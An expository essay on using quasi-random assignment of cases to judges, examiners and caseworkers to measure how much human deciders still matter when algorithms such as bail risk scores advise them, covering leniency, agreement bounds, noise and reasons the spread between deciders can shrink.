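# Measuring human influence on AI-assisted decisions through random assignment of cases to deciders

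## The question and the basic design

In many public institutions, including bail courts, patent offices and some employment agencies, a case goes to whichever official happens to be on duty, and that official decides it alone. Because this assignment is close to random, researchers can compare officials much as they would compare the groups in a clinical trial, and estimate how much a person's result depends on who decided. Many of these officials now get advice from an algorithm before they decide. Researchers can repeat the comparison as institutions introduce this advice, which is one way to track whether it still matters which human has the case.

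*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a bail court in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Judges there decide whether a person under arrest goes free until trial or waits in jail. They work mostly from a short report and usually decide before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes. The report gives two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation that follows automatically from the scores.

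One specimen report concerns a defendant with a score of 5 for missing court and 4 for a new arrest. It recommends release with in-person check-ins with an officer. The same page also lists facts that play no part in the scores, including that the defendant is homeless and is charged with endangering the welfare of children. A pretrial services officer wants harsher treatment, citing a threat to a victim, a witness or the community, signs of mental illness, and the fact that the defendant was already out awaiting trial on similar charges. About 60 judges staff this court in rotation, day and night. Several of them could have received this case, with the same scores and recommendation, and they might have disagreed about whether to release the defendant.

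### Why ask how much the human matters

The final decision in that court belongs to the judge, who may depart from the recommendation for any reason. An institution can formally keep this arrangement for years while its decisions drift towards the algorithm's recommendations. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar drift in whole states, where humans keep formal authority but rely increasingly on AI systems for advice about what to do, and even about what the law is, until they have little influence over the results. The paper calls for measures of human influence that could reveal this drift, and includes AI's role in legal processes as something to monitor.

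*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), among others, criticizes that scenario, but people can want to know whether the judges in one courthouse still make a difference without accepting a forecast about civilization. Knowing who is formally responsible doesn't answer that question. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a human operator may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes the judgment by shifting that person's attention and confidence.

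Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision with "no meaningful human involvement" counts as solely automated, and restrictions and safeguards apply if it is also significant for the person concerned. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, asks in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) for a human who has the authority to change the decision and whose review actually affects the outcome. An organisation can document authority with a job description, but impact is harder to document because a log of decisions doesn't distinguish automatic approval from a careful review that reached the same result. Comparing officials with one another gives some evidence of impact across an office, but it cannot show that anyone engaged with a particular file, and the regulator wants that engagement for every decision.

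### What each judge would have done

The *decider* is the person who decides a case, such as a judge, an examiner, a caseworker or a radiologist. The decisions that each decider would make in each case can be arranged in a table with a row for every case and a column for every decider. Each cell contains 1 if the decision would be favourable (here, release) and 0 if it would be unfavourable. These are called *potential decisions*, and the one in row *i* and column *j* is usually written D_i(j). When the court assigns case *i* to judge *j*, researchers can observe D_i(j) but never the other potential decisions in that row.

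The direct way to fill in a row is to give everyone the same case. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) describes an early exercise in which more than a hundred mathematics teachers graded the same exam and gave it anything from 28 to 92. A court can't hold 60 bail hearings for one defendant, but it can assign its cases by lot or by rotation, and many courts already do so for fairness or convenience.

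Chance makes up for the blank cells in the following way. Define a judge's *leniency*, p(j), as the average of the judge's whole column: the share of comparable cases in which judge *j* would release the defendant. Most of the column is blank, so nobody can compute this directly. But if files reach the judge without regard to what is in them, the cells that do get filled are a random sample of the column, and the judge's observed release rate estimates the average of all of it. In symbols, with J_i for the judge who got case *i* and D_i for the decision that judge made:

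E[D_i | J_i = j] = E[D_i(j) | J_i = j] = E[D_i(j)] = p(j)

The first equality holds because the judge who has the case is the one who decides it. The second relies on random assignment, and it fails if, say, one judge gets all the violent felonies. When assignment is random, the judges' caseloads are alike on average in everything that existed before assignment, including characteristics that were never recorded. Any remaining difference in release rates, apart from chance, comes from the judges.

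Offices seldom assign cases by lottery. In the bail court, a core group of judges covers the daytime shifts, while senior judges and judges from nearby cover nights and weekends. People arrested on a Saturday night may well differ from those arrested on a Tuesday morning, so the fair comparison is between judges who could have had the same shift in the same period. Assignment by rotation, shift or booking slot that is as good as random within an office and period is called *quasi-random assignment*.

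This is also why raw release or grant rates shouldn't be compared across offices. A patent examiner in a field where most applications are strong will look generous beside one in a field full of weak applications. The useful quantity is the *decider effect*, the difference between one decider's average decision and that of colleagues who could have received the same cases. Economists often call it a judge or examiner "fixed effect", and Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) call it relative leniency in *Leniency Designs*. In *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, Auerbach and Sobel (2026) apply the idea case by case in their definition. Their benchmark for each case an official handled is the decision expected from another official drawn at random from those eligible to take it.

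The design builds on an old observation that some judges are more severe than others. Chyn and colleagues recount that in 1932, criminologists in New Jersey compared how often trial judges imprisoned the convicted defendants randomly assigned to them. The most severe judge they studied imprisoned 57.7%, and the most lenient 33.6%.

### Where chance picks the decider

Chyn and colleagues count at least 136 studies that use differences of this kind. Most of them measure how jail, foster care or a patent affects the people or firms that get it. Random assignment makes this possible because comparable people end up with different treatment. The same settings can be used to study human influence by measuring the differences between the deciders themselves.

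Bail is the best-known setting. In the US immigration courts, judges grant or refuse asylum. The US Patent Office sorts applications by technology and sends each to a group of specialist examiners called an art unit. According to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, assignment to an examiner within the unit is effectively random. In Denmark, *What Works for the Unemployed?* uses the quasi-random assignment of jobseekers to caseworkers, who choose different programmes for similar people. Some employment offices elsewhere assign jobseekers to caseworkers by date of birth. Radiology also fits where scans go to whoever is on shift, and the decision there is a diagnosis or a request for further tests.

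In child protection, some deciders are investigators who choose whether a child goes to a foster home. An earlier decision is whether to investigate a household at all. In the agency that *Better Together?* (2025) describes, a social worker reads the algorithm's risk scores aloud to a group that discusses the referral, which makes it harder to name a single decider.

### Three judges, 100 cases each

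Suppose three judges each receive 100 randomly assigned cases. The algorithm's *recommendation* depends only on the case file, and the three caseloads are alike, so it favours release in 75 of each judge's cases. In practice, this number would vary slightly between judges. An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation in either direction.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
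| Recommendation is release | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Recommendation is release, judge detains | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| Recommendation is detention, judge releases | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Defendants released | 80 | 70 | 60 |

Judges A, B and C have estimated leniencies of 80%, 70% and 60%. A's colleagues release 65% on average, so A's decider effect is +15 percentage points. B's is zero and C's is −15. Some researchers instead subtract the average of the whole office, including the judge's own cases, which gives +10, zero and −10. With equal caseloads, the first version is J/(J − 1) times the second, where J is the number of judges, so the choice matters a good deal with three judges but hardly at all with 60.

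The *between-decider spread* is the variance, or the standard deviation, of the true decider effects across the office. Estimating it requires removing sampling error, which would be considerable with only 100 cases per judge.

*Adherence* is how often a decider follows the recommendation. It is 85% for A, 85% for B and 79% for C. A and B override equally often but differ by ten points in leniency, because A mostly overrides to release people and B mostly overrides to detain them. An office that tracks only override rates would miss this difference. Adherence is also a poor measure of the algorithm's influence, because a judge who follows a recommendation might have made the same decision without it.

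### Which human, and whether a human at all

The effect of *which* human decides is easily confused with the effect of having a human decide at all, instead of always following the algorithm's recommendation. In the example, the first effect is quite large, since moving a typical case from Judge C to Judge A raises the chance of release by 20 percentage points. The second effect is measured against the *algorithm-alone counterfactual*, which is the set of decisions and outcomes that would follow from always applying the recommendation. The algorithm alone would release 225 of the 300 defendants in the example. The judges release 210, and they depart from the recommendation in 51 cases, or 17%.

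This counterfactual is easy to work out for decisions, because the algorithm's recommendation is in the case file. It is harder to work out for outcomes, because a court observes misconduct only among the defendants its judges release. If the algorithm recommended release but the judge detained the defendant, nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved. This is the problem of *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds it well beyond criminal justice, wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out. Randomly assigning cases to judges who differ in leniency offers a way around it.

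Another baseline is the same judge working without the algorithm. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, distinguishes between the human alone, the machine alone and the human with the machine. The distinction matters because a tool may predict better than judges do and still fail to improve their decisions when they receive it as advice. If judges routinely disregard the tool, its accuracy makes little practical difference. The effect of the advice is the difference between the judge's decisions with it and without it. The table above contains only decisions made with the advice, so it cannot show that effect.

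Whether it matters which judge decides a case and whether it matters that a judge decides it at all can have very different answers. If all three judges followed the recommendation in every case, each would release 75 of every 100 defendants, and neither swapping the judges nor removing them would change anything. Now suppose that 15 of every 100 defendants have threatened a witness. The algorithm takes no account of threats and recommends release for all 15, but every judge detains them and otherwise follows the recommendation. Each judge now releases 60. The decider effects are all zero, because each defendant would get the same decision from any of the judges, but 15 defendants in every 100 are detained who would have been released if the recommendation had been followed without a judge.

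A gap in leniency does imply a minimum number of overrides, because two judges who both follow the recommendation can't decide the same case differently. A and C are 20 points apart, so their override rates must add up to at least 20% (in the table they add up to 36%). Overall release rates can hide these overrides. If the algorithm had recommended release for 70 of every 100 defendants, the three judges' combined release rate would have matched it exactly, even though A and C would still have been 20 points apart.

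## What differences between deciders measure, and what they leave out

The 20-point gap between Judges A and C is a difference between two averages. A defendant, who has only one case, would rather know whether the other judge would have decided it differently. Ordinary court records give good estimates of the averages, but only loose limits on how often two judges would decide the same case differently.

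### A spread of averages

Take a pool of N cases that any of J deciders could have received, such as all the weekday daytime arrests in one courthouse over a year. In symbols, decider *j*'s leniency in this pool is

p(j) = (1/N) Σ_i D_i(j)

With p̄ for the mean of the J leniencies, the between-decider spread is the variance

σ² = (1/J) Σ_j (p(j) − p̄)²

or its square root σ, which is easier to read because it is in percentage points. If the true leniencies of Judges A, B and C are 80%, 70% and 60%, the variance is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.0067, and the standard deviation is 8.2 points. (Comparing each judge with colleagues only gives 12.2.) An office with separate day and night pools needs a spread for each, which it can then average by caseload.

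The formula does not depend on *which* defendants a judge releases. If the 1s and 0s in Judge A's column were shuffled at random, A would release a quite different set of people, but σ would stay the same. The shuffle would change A's agreement with other judges, where agreement between deciders *j* and *k* is the share of rows in which D_i(j) and D_i(k) match.

Auerbach and Sobel give the example of two judges who each grant asylum in half of all cases. The judges could favour the same half and always agree, favour opposite halves and never agree, or decide independently and agree half the time. The spread between their grant rates is zero in all three situations, and because each case goes to only one judge, court records don't show which one holds.

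### What two averages imply about agreement

The averages do rule some things out. Suppose that A's and C's leniencies of 80% and 60% are exact, and let x be the number of defendants in every 100 whom both would release. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | C releases | C detains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A releases | x | 80 − x | 80 |
| A detains | 60 − x | x − 40 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

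No cell can be negative, so x lies between 40 and 60. The judges disagree in (80 − x) + (60 − x) = 140 − 2x cases, which is 20 when x is 60 and 60 when x is 40. They therefore agree on at least 40% of cases and at most 80%. The same steps work for any two deciders:

|p(j) − p(k)| ≤ share of cases they decide differently ≤ min{p(j) + p(k), 2 − p(j) − p(k)}

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Disagreement is lowest when one judge releases everyone the other would, plus some more, and highest when the judges' releases overlap as little as the totals permit.

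The maximum possible disagreement looks far-fetched, and this can be checked at the US Supreme Court because its justices vote on the same cases. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) compares the votes of Justices Thomas and Ginsburg from the 2000 to 2009 terms. Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ginsburg 62%, so from these rates alone they could have disagreed in anything from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%, which is much closer to the minimum but includes the 4% of all cases in which Thomas cast the liberal vote and Ginsburg the conservative one. In a comparison of averages, those cases cancel out an equal number in which the votes were reversed.

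The maximum possible rate of disagreement is lower with more than two judges, because three people who each answer yes or no can't all disagree with one another. Fischman gives the example of a court of seven judges with leniencies from 10% to 60%, where two judges drawn at random would disagree on at least 21% and at most 50.5% of cases. The minimum is the average difference in leniency between pairs of judges. If leniencies roughly follow a bell curve, that average is about 1.13 times their standard deviation, so with a standard deviation of 10 points, two randomly chosen deciders would disagree on at least 11% of cases.

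Facts about the cases can narrow the range further. In the earlier example, the algorithm recommended release in 75 cases out of 100. Judge A would detain 5 of those defendants and C would detain 18, so they disagree about at least 13 and at most 23. Of the other 25 defendants, A would release 10 and C would release 3, so they disagree about at least 7 and at most 13. The range for the whole caseload therefore narrows from 20%–60% to 20%–36%. The minimum stays the same here, but it can rise when one judge is stricter than the other with some kinds of case and more lenient with others.

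### Disparity and agreement in Auerbach and Sobel

Auerbach and Sobel's basic measure compares a judge with a randomly drawn eligible colleague, averaged over the cases the judge handled. A variant averages over every case the judge could have received, but Auerbach and Sobel set it aside because institutions usually evaluate people on the work they did.

An average disparity can hide differences that cancel out. A judge who grants asylum 20 points more often than colleagues to applicants from one country, and 20 points less often to an equal number from another, has an average disparity of zero. The *absolute disparity* avoids this by dropping the plus and minus signs before averaging over types of case. For this judge it is 20 points. Two judges can still disagree about individual applicants of the same type, so the absolute disparity is also only a lower bound on disagreement, though a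 closer one than the plain difference in averages.

Their agreement measure is the probability that the judge and the randomly drawn colleague would decide a case the same way. The widely used kappa statistic corrects for chance by comparing actual agreement with what two independent raters would reach. They decline to make this correction because they see no reason to use that baseline for judges who read the same file.

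Two further assumptions narrow the bounds. Both concern evidence that both judges would see but that the database doesn't record, such as an applicant's testimony. The first is that once a judge has all the evidence, recorded or not, the decision doesn't depend on what the other judge would do. The second is that evidence that makes one judge more likely to grant asylum never makes the other less likely to.

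Together these assumptions rule out a negative covariance between the two judges' decisions. The share of cases that both A and C would release is 0.8 × 0.6 plus the covariance, so it is at least 48%. Likewise, the share that both would detain is at least 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. They therefore agree on at least 56% of cases, compared with a minimum of 40% without these assumptions.

The more the unrecorded evidence moves both judges in the same direction, the further agreement rises above that level. Nobody can observe this shared effect, so Auerbach and Sobel express it as a multiple, α, of the covariance that the recorded facts produce. An α of 0 means the unrecorded evidence adds nothing, and an α of 1 means it adds as much as all the recorded facts. They report results for several values of α and cap agreement at its upper bound.

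### Refugee roulette

This distinction has caused the most argument in the case of the US immigration courts. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges and 133,000 by the asylum officers who hear many claims first. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building granted it to 88%. In one regional asylum office, some officers accepted no Chinese applicants while others accepted up to 68%.

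They also counted judges whose grant rates were more than 50% above or below their court's average. In a court averaging 40%, that would mean a rate under 20% or over 60%. For applicants from the main refugee-producing countries, 9 of 31 judges in New York, 7 of 22 in Los Angeles and 8 of 24 in Miami were that far from the average. They concluded that in many cases the most important moment is when a clerk randomly assigns the application.

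Ramji-Nogales and colleagues argue for reform on grounds of equal treatment, because a person's life or liberty shouldn't depend on the preferences of whichever official gets the file. They recommend more comprehensive training and more effective, independent appeals, but not quotas that would force adjudicators towards a common grant rate. According to Fischman, they accepted that bureaucratic controls would make decisions more consistent but feared the controls would also lead to more wrong decisions and make adjudicators less independent. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky shared those objections and, according to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, cautioned against drastic responses to the disparities.

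Auerbach and Sobel dispute both the comparisons and the conclusion. Two judges who served in different years couldn't have received the same cases, even in a court that assigns at random. Some people apply for asylum only after they learn who their judge is, so the judge can affect who applies. The 2007 study also left out abandoned and withdrawn applications. Fischman found that applicants were more likely to abandon or withdraw their applications when they were assigned a strict judge, so leaving them out distorts the comparison.

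For their own analysis, Auerbach and Sobel use only people who applied before they had a judge, and who filed between May 2007 and September 2014. They attribute each case to the first judge assigned and compare that judge with others who held first hearings on the same day. This leaves 92,218 cases in the 16 largest courts. Average agreement, weighted by caseload, depends on the assumption about unrecorded evidence:

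| Assumption | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 62.7% |
| Unrecorded evidence adds nothing (α = 0) | 73% |
| It counts for as much as the recorded facts (α = 1) | 78.2% |
| Twice as much (α = 2) | 82.7% |
| Three times as much (α = 3) | 85.9% |
| Highest possible | 88.4% |

They consider an α of 1 more than reasonable, since the database has no information about the merits of individual claims. An agreement rate of 78% is roughly what a court of eight judges would have if, in each case, seven would decide one way and one the other. They conclude that earlier condemnation of the immigration judges as biased is largely unsubstantiated.

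The criticism of the comparisons is stronger than the criticism of the inference. Two judges can have the same grant rate and still disagree about every case, but if their rates differ, they must disagree about some cases. If the two Miami judges faced the same pool of Colombian applicants, they would have disagreed about at least 83% of them. A researcher who treats the disparity in grant rates as a measure of agreement will therefore usually understate how much judges disagree.

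Focusing on extremes does exaggerate the differences between judges. A government audit cited by Auerbach and Sobel found that New York judges' grant rates for this type of application ran from 22.9% to 83.3% from 2007 to 2014, a range of 60 points. Auerbach and Sobel's own measure, absolute disparity, averages over all cases and judges, and is 21 points for the New York court. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, by TRAC, a data centre at Syracuse University, also reports ranges, with a typical applicant's chances running from 15% to 71% depending on the judge.

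But 21 points is still large, because it means that at least a fifth of applications in New York, which handles about a third of all the cases, would have ended differently before another eligible judge. Fischman had earlier restricted the comparison to 2,593 Chinese applicants in the same court in 2003, counting abandoned and withdrawn claims as refusals, and found that at least 28.8% would have ended differently. The two estimates cover different years and applicants, but they are closer than the dispute over impartiality suggests.

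Some of the high agreement elsewhere may also be due to chance. In West Los Angeles, judges granted only 8.8% of applications, and two judges who each picked 8.8% of cases by lottery would agree 84% of the time. Across all 16 courts, lotteries at each court's own grant rate would produce 67.5% agreement, about 11 points below the preferred estimate. Grant rates alone don't determine the lowest possible agreement, however. It was 69% in Washington and 43% in Chicago, although the two courts granted similar shares of applications (33.7% and 29.9%).

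Two choices in the data probably inflate measured agreement between judges. First, the data attribute each result to one judge, but the first and last hearings had different judges in 28.7% of cases, so some results partly reflect another judge's work. Second, the data group formal denials with all other cases that were "not granted". Judges formally denied only 10.3% of applications, and most of the "not granted" cases ended in other ways, such as withdrawal, abandonment or administrative closure. Two judges count as agreeing on such a case even if neither would have ruled on its merits.

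### Level, pattern and occasion noise

An average leaves out what Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call *noise*, the unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. In one sentencing study described in their book *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average.

*Level noise* is the variation in how severe judges are on average. *Pattern noise* comes from judges responding differently to particular kinds of case. Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, imagines a Judge Williams who is reluctant to give disability benefits for depression or anxiety but not for chronic pain, and a Judge Johnson with the opposite pattern. *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, who may be stricter when tired than when rested. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the scheme to cancer doctors,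 counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise and writes

(system noise)² = (level noise)² + (pattern noise)²

System noise, level noise and pattern noise can all be defined from the table of potential decisions. System noise squared is the variance across deciders in each row, averaged over all rows. Level noise squared is the variance of the column averages, or σ². The remainder is pattern noise squared, which does not affect σ. If half of all claims involve depression and half chronic pain, and Williams grants only one kind and Johnson only the other, they disagree about every claimant, but σ is zero because each grants half the claims.

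With yes-or-no decisions, a difference in leniency alone can produce pattern noise. Suppose A and C rank all defendants identically, but A draws the line at 80% and C at 60%. They disagree only about the 20% of defendants between the two lines, so the effect of changing judges varies from case to case. In a court with just these two judges, system noise squared is 0.05 and σ² is only 0.01. The remaining 0.04 counts as pattern noise, even though neither judge has an unusual view of any kind of case. The gap in leniency therefore gives a better minimum for disagreement than the square of the gap.

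With occasion noise, a judge might decide the same file differently on another day, so each cell of the table holds a probability instead of a fixed decision. The judge's leniency is the average of those probabilities. Day-today differences average out over a large caseload, so they don't change the true spread in leniency between judges, but they do make two judges less likely to agree on a file. This complicates the study of human influence, because occasion noise shows that a human affected the result but could exist in an office where it made no difference which human decided the case.

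Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise is often the largest of the three kinds of noise. Canadian refugee appeals make it possible to measure disagreement that average approval rates miss, because one judge decides whether an appeal deserves a hearing and another then hears it. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, compares first-stage judges who approve the same share of appeals. If one judge's approved claimants win more often at the second stage, the two judges must have approved different people. Using a statistical model of both stages, Norris estimates that judges with identical approval rates, and so no measured spread between them, would still disagree on 13% of claimants. Norris also finds suggestive evidence that this disagreement comes more from errors in reading individual cases than from differences in ideology or legal interpretation.

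A later version of *Judicial Errors* drops much of that model and derives bounds instead. It finds disagreement in at least 17% of appeals, in a court that approves only 14% of them on average. Existing methods had put the figure at a little under 7%. Studies that give many people the same case measure such disagreement directly.

Agreement between deciders, like the spread, doesn't measure a tendency they all share. Fischman imagines two judges who make the same wrong decision in every case. They are perfectly consistent, and adding a third judge who is always right would make the court less consistent.

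This limits what an office can learn by tracking the spread in its deciders' rates over time. Suppose Judges A and C once released 80% and 60% of defendants, and both release 70% after an algorithm begins to advise them. The minimum possible disagreement falls from 20% of defendants to zero, but the maximum stays at 60%. The judges may now agree about everyone, or they may disagree about more defendants than before. Fischman warns that the ranges before and after a reform will typically overlap, so one can't tell from grant rates alone whether judges have become more consistent.

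## Why the spread may shrink when an algorithm advises

Deciders' rates may move closer together after their office introduces an algorithm. This is often partly because the deciders have started to follow its advice. But other changes can narrow the spread just as much, and some of them leave the deciders' judgment as independent as it was before.

### Averaging one's own view with a score

Imagine that each judge in an office rates every defendant's suitability for release from 0 to 100 and releases those above a cut-off of 50. Without advice, judge *j*'s rating of defendant *i* is

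c_i + b_j + e_ij

Here c_i is what the facts of the case suggest to judges in general, b_j is the judge's personal tendency to rate high or low, and e_ij is occasion noise. Now an algorithm gives every judge the same score s_i for this defendant, and each judge puts a weight *w* on it, between 0 and 1. The final rating is

(1 − w)(c_i + b_j + e_ij) + w s_i

The case facts and the score are the same whichever judge has the case, so apart from noise, the final ratings of judges *j* and *k* differ by (1 − w)(b_j − b_k). Personal differences are thus multiplied by (1 − w). If the judges' tendencies have a standard deviation of 6 points and w is 0.5, the standard deviation of their effect on the final ratings is 3 points. The variance falls by three quarters, from 36 to 9.

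People seem to average in roughly this way. In an online experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. They tended to put the same weight on the algorithm whether or not they had valuable information that it lacked. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then showed them an AI recommendation and let them revise. Those who revised made about half of the suggested change, but 19% didn't revise, so a single w for everyone is a simplification. w may also depend on how much people trust themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, find that people respond too little to AI predictions more because they overrate their own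 information than because they underrate the AI.

Averaging in the score would shrink the judges' differences just as much if the score only restated the criminal record they had already read. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the information that the AI adds to what the human already knows as a separate part of the effect of advice. It also studies correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they rest on the same evidence. A judge who averages in a score computed from a record they have already read counts that record twice.

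When decisions are yes or no, averaging a judge's rating with the algorithm's score does not always reduce disagreement. If the score is exactly at the cut-off of 50, averaging halves the rating's distance from the cut-off but never moves it to the other side. A judge whose rating drops from 56 to 53 still releases the defendant. Judges therefore disagree about borderline scores as much as they did without the algorithm. Their release rates converge only because clearly high or low scores move strict and lenient judges to the same side of the cut-off.

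The overall effect depends on how closely the score tracks the judges' own ratings. Suppose both follow bell curves with the same spread across cases, their correlation is 0.5, and w is again 0.5. Averaging halves the personal differences, but it also shrinks the case-to-case variation to 87% of its former size. Relative to that variation, the personal differences fall to 0.5/0.87, or 58% of their former size, instead of 50%.

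The model also assumes that judges differ in how they estimate a defendant's risk. If they agree about the risk, but one will accept a 40% chance of a missed court date and another 60%, giving them the same estimate will not bring their cut-offs closer together.

### The same fall without any averaging

A spread of 6 points can shrink to 3 even if every judge ignores the tool's score. Judges who have little evidence rely on general impressions of how defendants behave, and those impressions vary from judge to judge. If a judge's impression and the evidence are equally precise, a sensible judge gives each a weight of one half. If the tool's report then sets out the defendant's full court history, and this makes the evidence three times as precise, the impression's weight falls to 1/(1 + 3), or one quarter. The differences that come from impressions therefore halve, even though every judge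 has checked the history and reached an independent conclusion.

The child protection trial in *Better Together?* shows that a tool can change decisions in this way. Teams of social workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 for a random set of reported families. The score was computed from past records that the teams could already look up, and they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, yet the teams didn't investigate children with high scores more often. Their discussion notes suggest that the tool drew their attention to things the score left out, such as family structure and recent changes at home. If a change like that made deciders more alike, a falling spread would be a poor sign of deference.

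Advice can also change what a mistake costs the person who makes it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, consider a judge who bears a cost C₁ for detaining someone who would have behaved and C₂ for releasing someone who goes on to miss court or commit a crime. The judge releases a defendant as long as the chance of misconduct is no higher than

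C₁/(C₁ + C₂)

They then add a personal cost, Δ, for any mistake made against the recommendation, because such a mistake might bring an audit or a public backlash. After a recommendation to detain, the highest acceptable risk falls to C₁/(C₁ + C₂ + Δ). After a recommendation to release, it rises to (C₁ + Δ)/(C₁ + C₂ + Δ). Take a strict judge with costs of 2 and 3, a lenient judge with costs of 3 and 2, and a Δ of 5 for both:

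| Highest risk at which the judge will release | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Recommendation is detention | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Recommendation is release | 70% | 80% | 10 points |

The gap has halved although neither judge has learned anything. If the strict judge hears something in court that puts a defendant's risk at 35%, the judge would release the defendant without a recommendation but detain them if the algorithm recommends detention. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that adherence rises while the judge's private knowledge goes unused. They cite Albright's work on bail, which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks.

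Radiologists have reason to fear this kind of blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. When a radiologist working without AI had missed a brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient. Half did so if an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters if the AI had found it. Fear of such a verdict could make radiologists cautious about overruling the software, even if they have never lost a trial.

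An office may also adopt a common policy when it adopts the tool. If a new chief judge persuades the judges to move halfway towards a shared standard, each b_j becomes 0.5 b_j, just as if they had put a weight of one half on a score.

Something like this may have happened in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which in 2014 adopted the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool that scores defendants on nine facts about their age, charges and record. The county also trained court staff in risk-based decisions and encouraged release without money bail. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) reports that courts then set money bail less often and jailed fewer people at the start of a case. Most of this change came at a hearing before a magistrate, who didn't yet have the score. The judges who saw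 it at the next hearing changed their decisions little, perhaps because they already had scores from an older tool. Redcross and colleagues attribute the effects mainly to the rest of the reform, though their comparison of trends before and after 2014 can't confirm this.

The cases may also change. Suppose the judges differ by 12 points in half of all cases and agree about the other half, so the spread in their overall rates is 6 points. If the contested cases fall to a quarter of the caseload, the spread falls to 3. Random assignment does not prevent this, because it makes caseloads alike between judges in the same period, not between one year and the next. Dane County, Wisconsin, began to issue more citations instead of making arrests while the A2J Lab was running a trial of the same tool there. If those citations mostly go to people whom every judge would have released, a larger share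 of the remaining cases will be contested and the spread should rise. A reform that settles contested cases before they reach a judge would shrink the spread.

### When almost everyone goes free

A change in the overall release rate can also narrow the spread, even if the judges differ as much as before. Statisticians often handle this with a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 95% becomes 1.64. If *a* is the office's average position and t_j is how far judge *j* is from it, then

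p(j) = Φ(a + t_j)

where Φ converts the position back into a percentage. Let t_j have a standard deviation of 0.15 throughout. The effect on release rates is roughly 0.15 times the height of the bell curve at *a*:

| Average release rate | Height of the curve | Spread in release rates | Judges one standard deviation either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.386 | 5.8 points | 54.1% and 65.7% |
| 95% | 0.103 | 1.5 points | 93.3% and 96.4% |

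The variance of the release rates falls by 93%. Anyone who attributed this drop to averaging would infer a w of about 0.73, even though the office's judges might ignore the algorithm completely. The variance also shrinks when rates are near zero, so courts that grant very few asylum claims will tend to look consistent.

Which scale to use depends on the question. Percentage points suit questions about defendants, because the choice of judge matters less to a defendant when 95% go free. They mislead someone studying the judges, who are no more alike than they were. The probit scale corrects for this only if the bell curve describes the cases fairly well. It also needs a lot of data at high release rates, since a judge with 100 cases would detain about five people.

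### No spread with strong human influence, and the reverse

In the earlier example, the judges all detained the same 15 defendants for threatening a witness, so their release rates had no spread, but their shared rate still differed from the algorithm's. That difference can also disappear if judges override the algorithm in both directions. Suppose every judge overrides it in the same 20 cases out of 100, detaining ten people it would release and releasing ten it would detain. Every judge then has the same release rate as the algorithm, although the judges have changed the result for a fifth of defendants.

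In the averaging model, such overrides belong to c_i, which cancels out of the difference between two judges' ratings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the facts judges can use into those the algorithm also has and those it lacks, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. If every judge notices the tattoo and reacts the same way, it affects many decisions but adds nothing to the spread.

Shared prejudices cancel out for the same reason. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models an evaluator's bias as having three parts, one shared by everyone, one shared by those who sit together, and one specific to the evaluator. Comparing colleagues from one office reveals only the third part, because they share the first two.

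Researchers who count overrides often find that most go in the same direction. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release, which raises detention rates. In Mecklenburg County, Redcross and colleagues found that judges' conditions matched the recommendation in 61% of cases and were generally less strict when they differed. To the extent that judges in one court deviate from the algorithm in the same direction, researchers can detect it only by comparing the judges' release rates with the algorithm's, not with each other's.

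The spread can also grow without any gain in judgment, if some judges defer to the algorithm more than others. Give each judge a separate weight, w_j, unrelated to the judge's personal tendency, and let D be the gap between the average score and the judges' average rating without advice. The variance of the judges' average ratings is then

E[(1 − w_j)²] × Var(b_j) + Var(w_j) × D²

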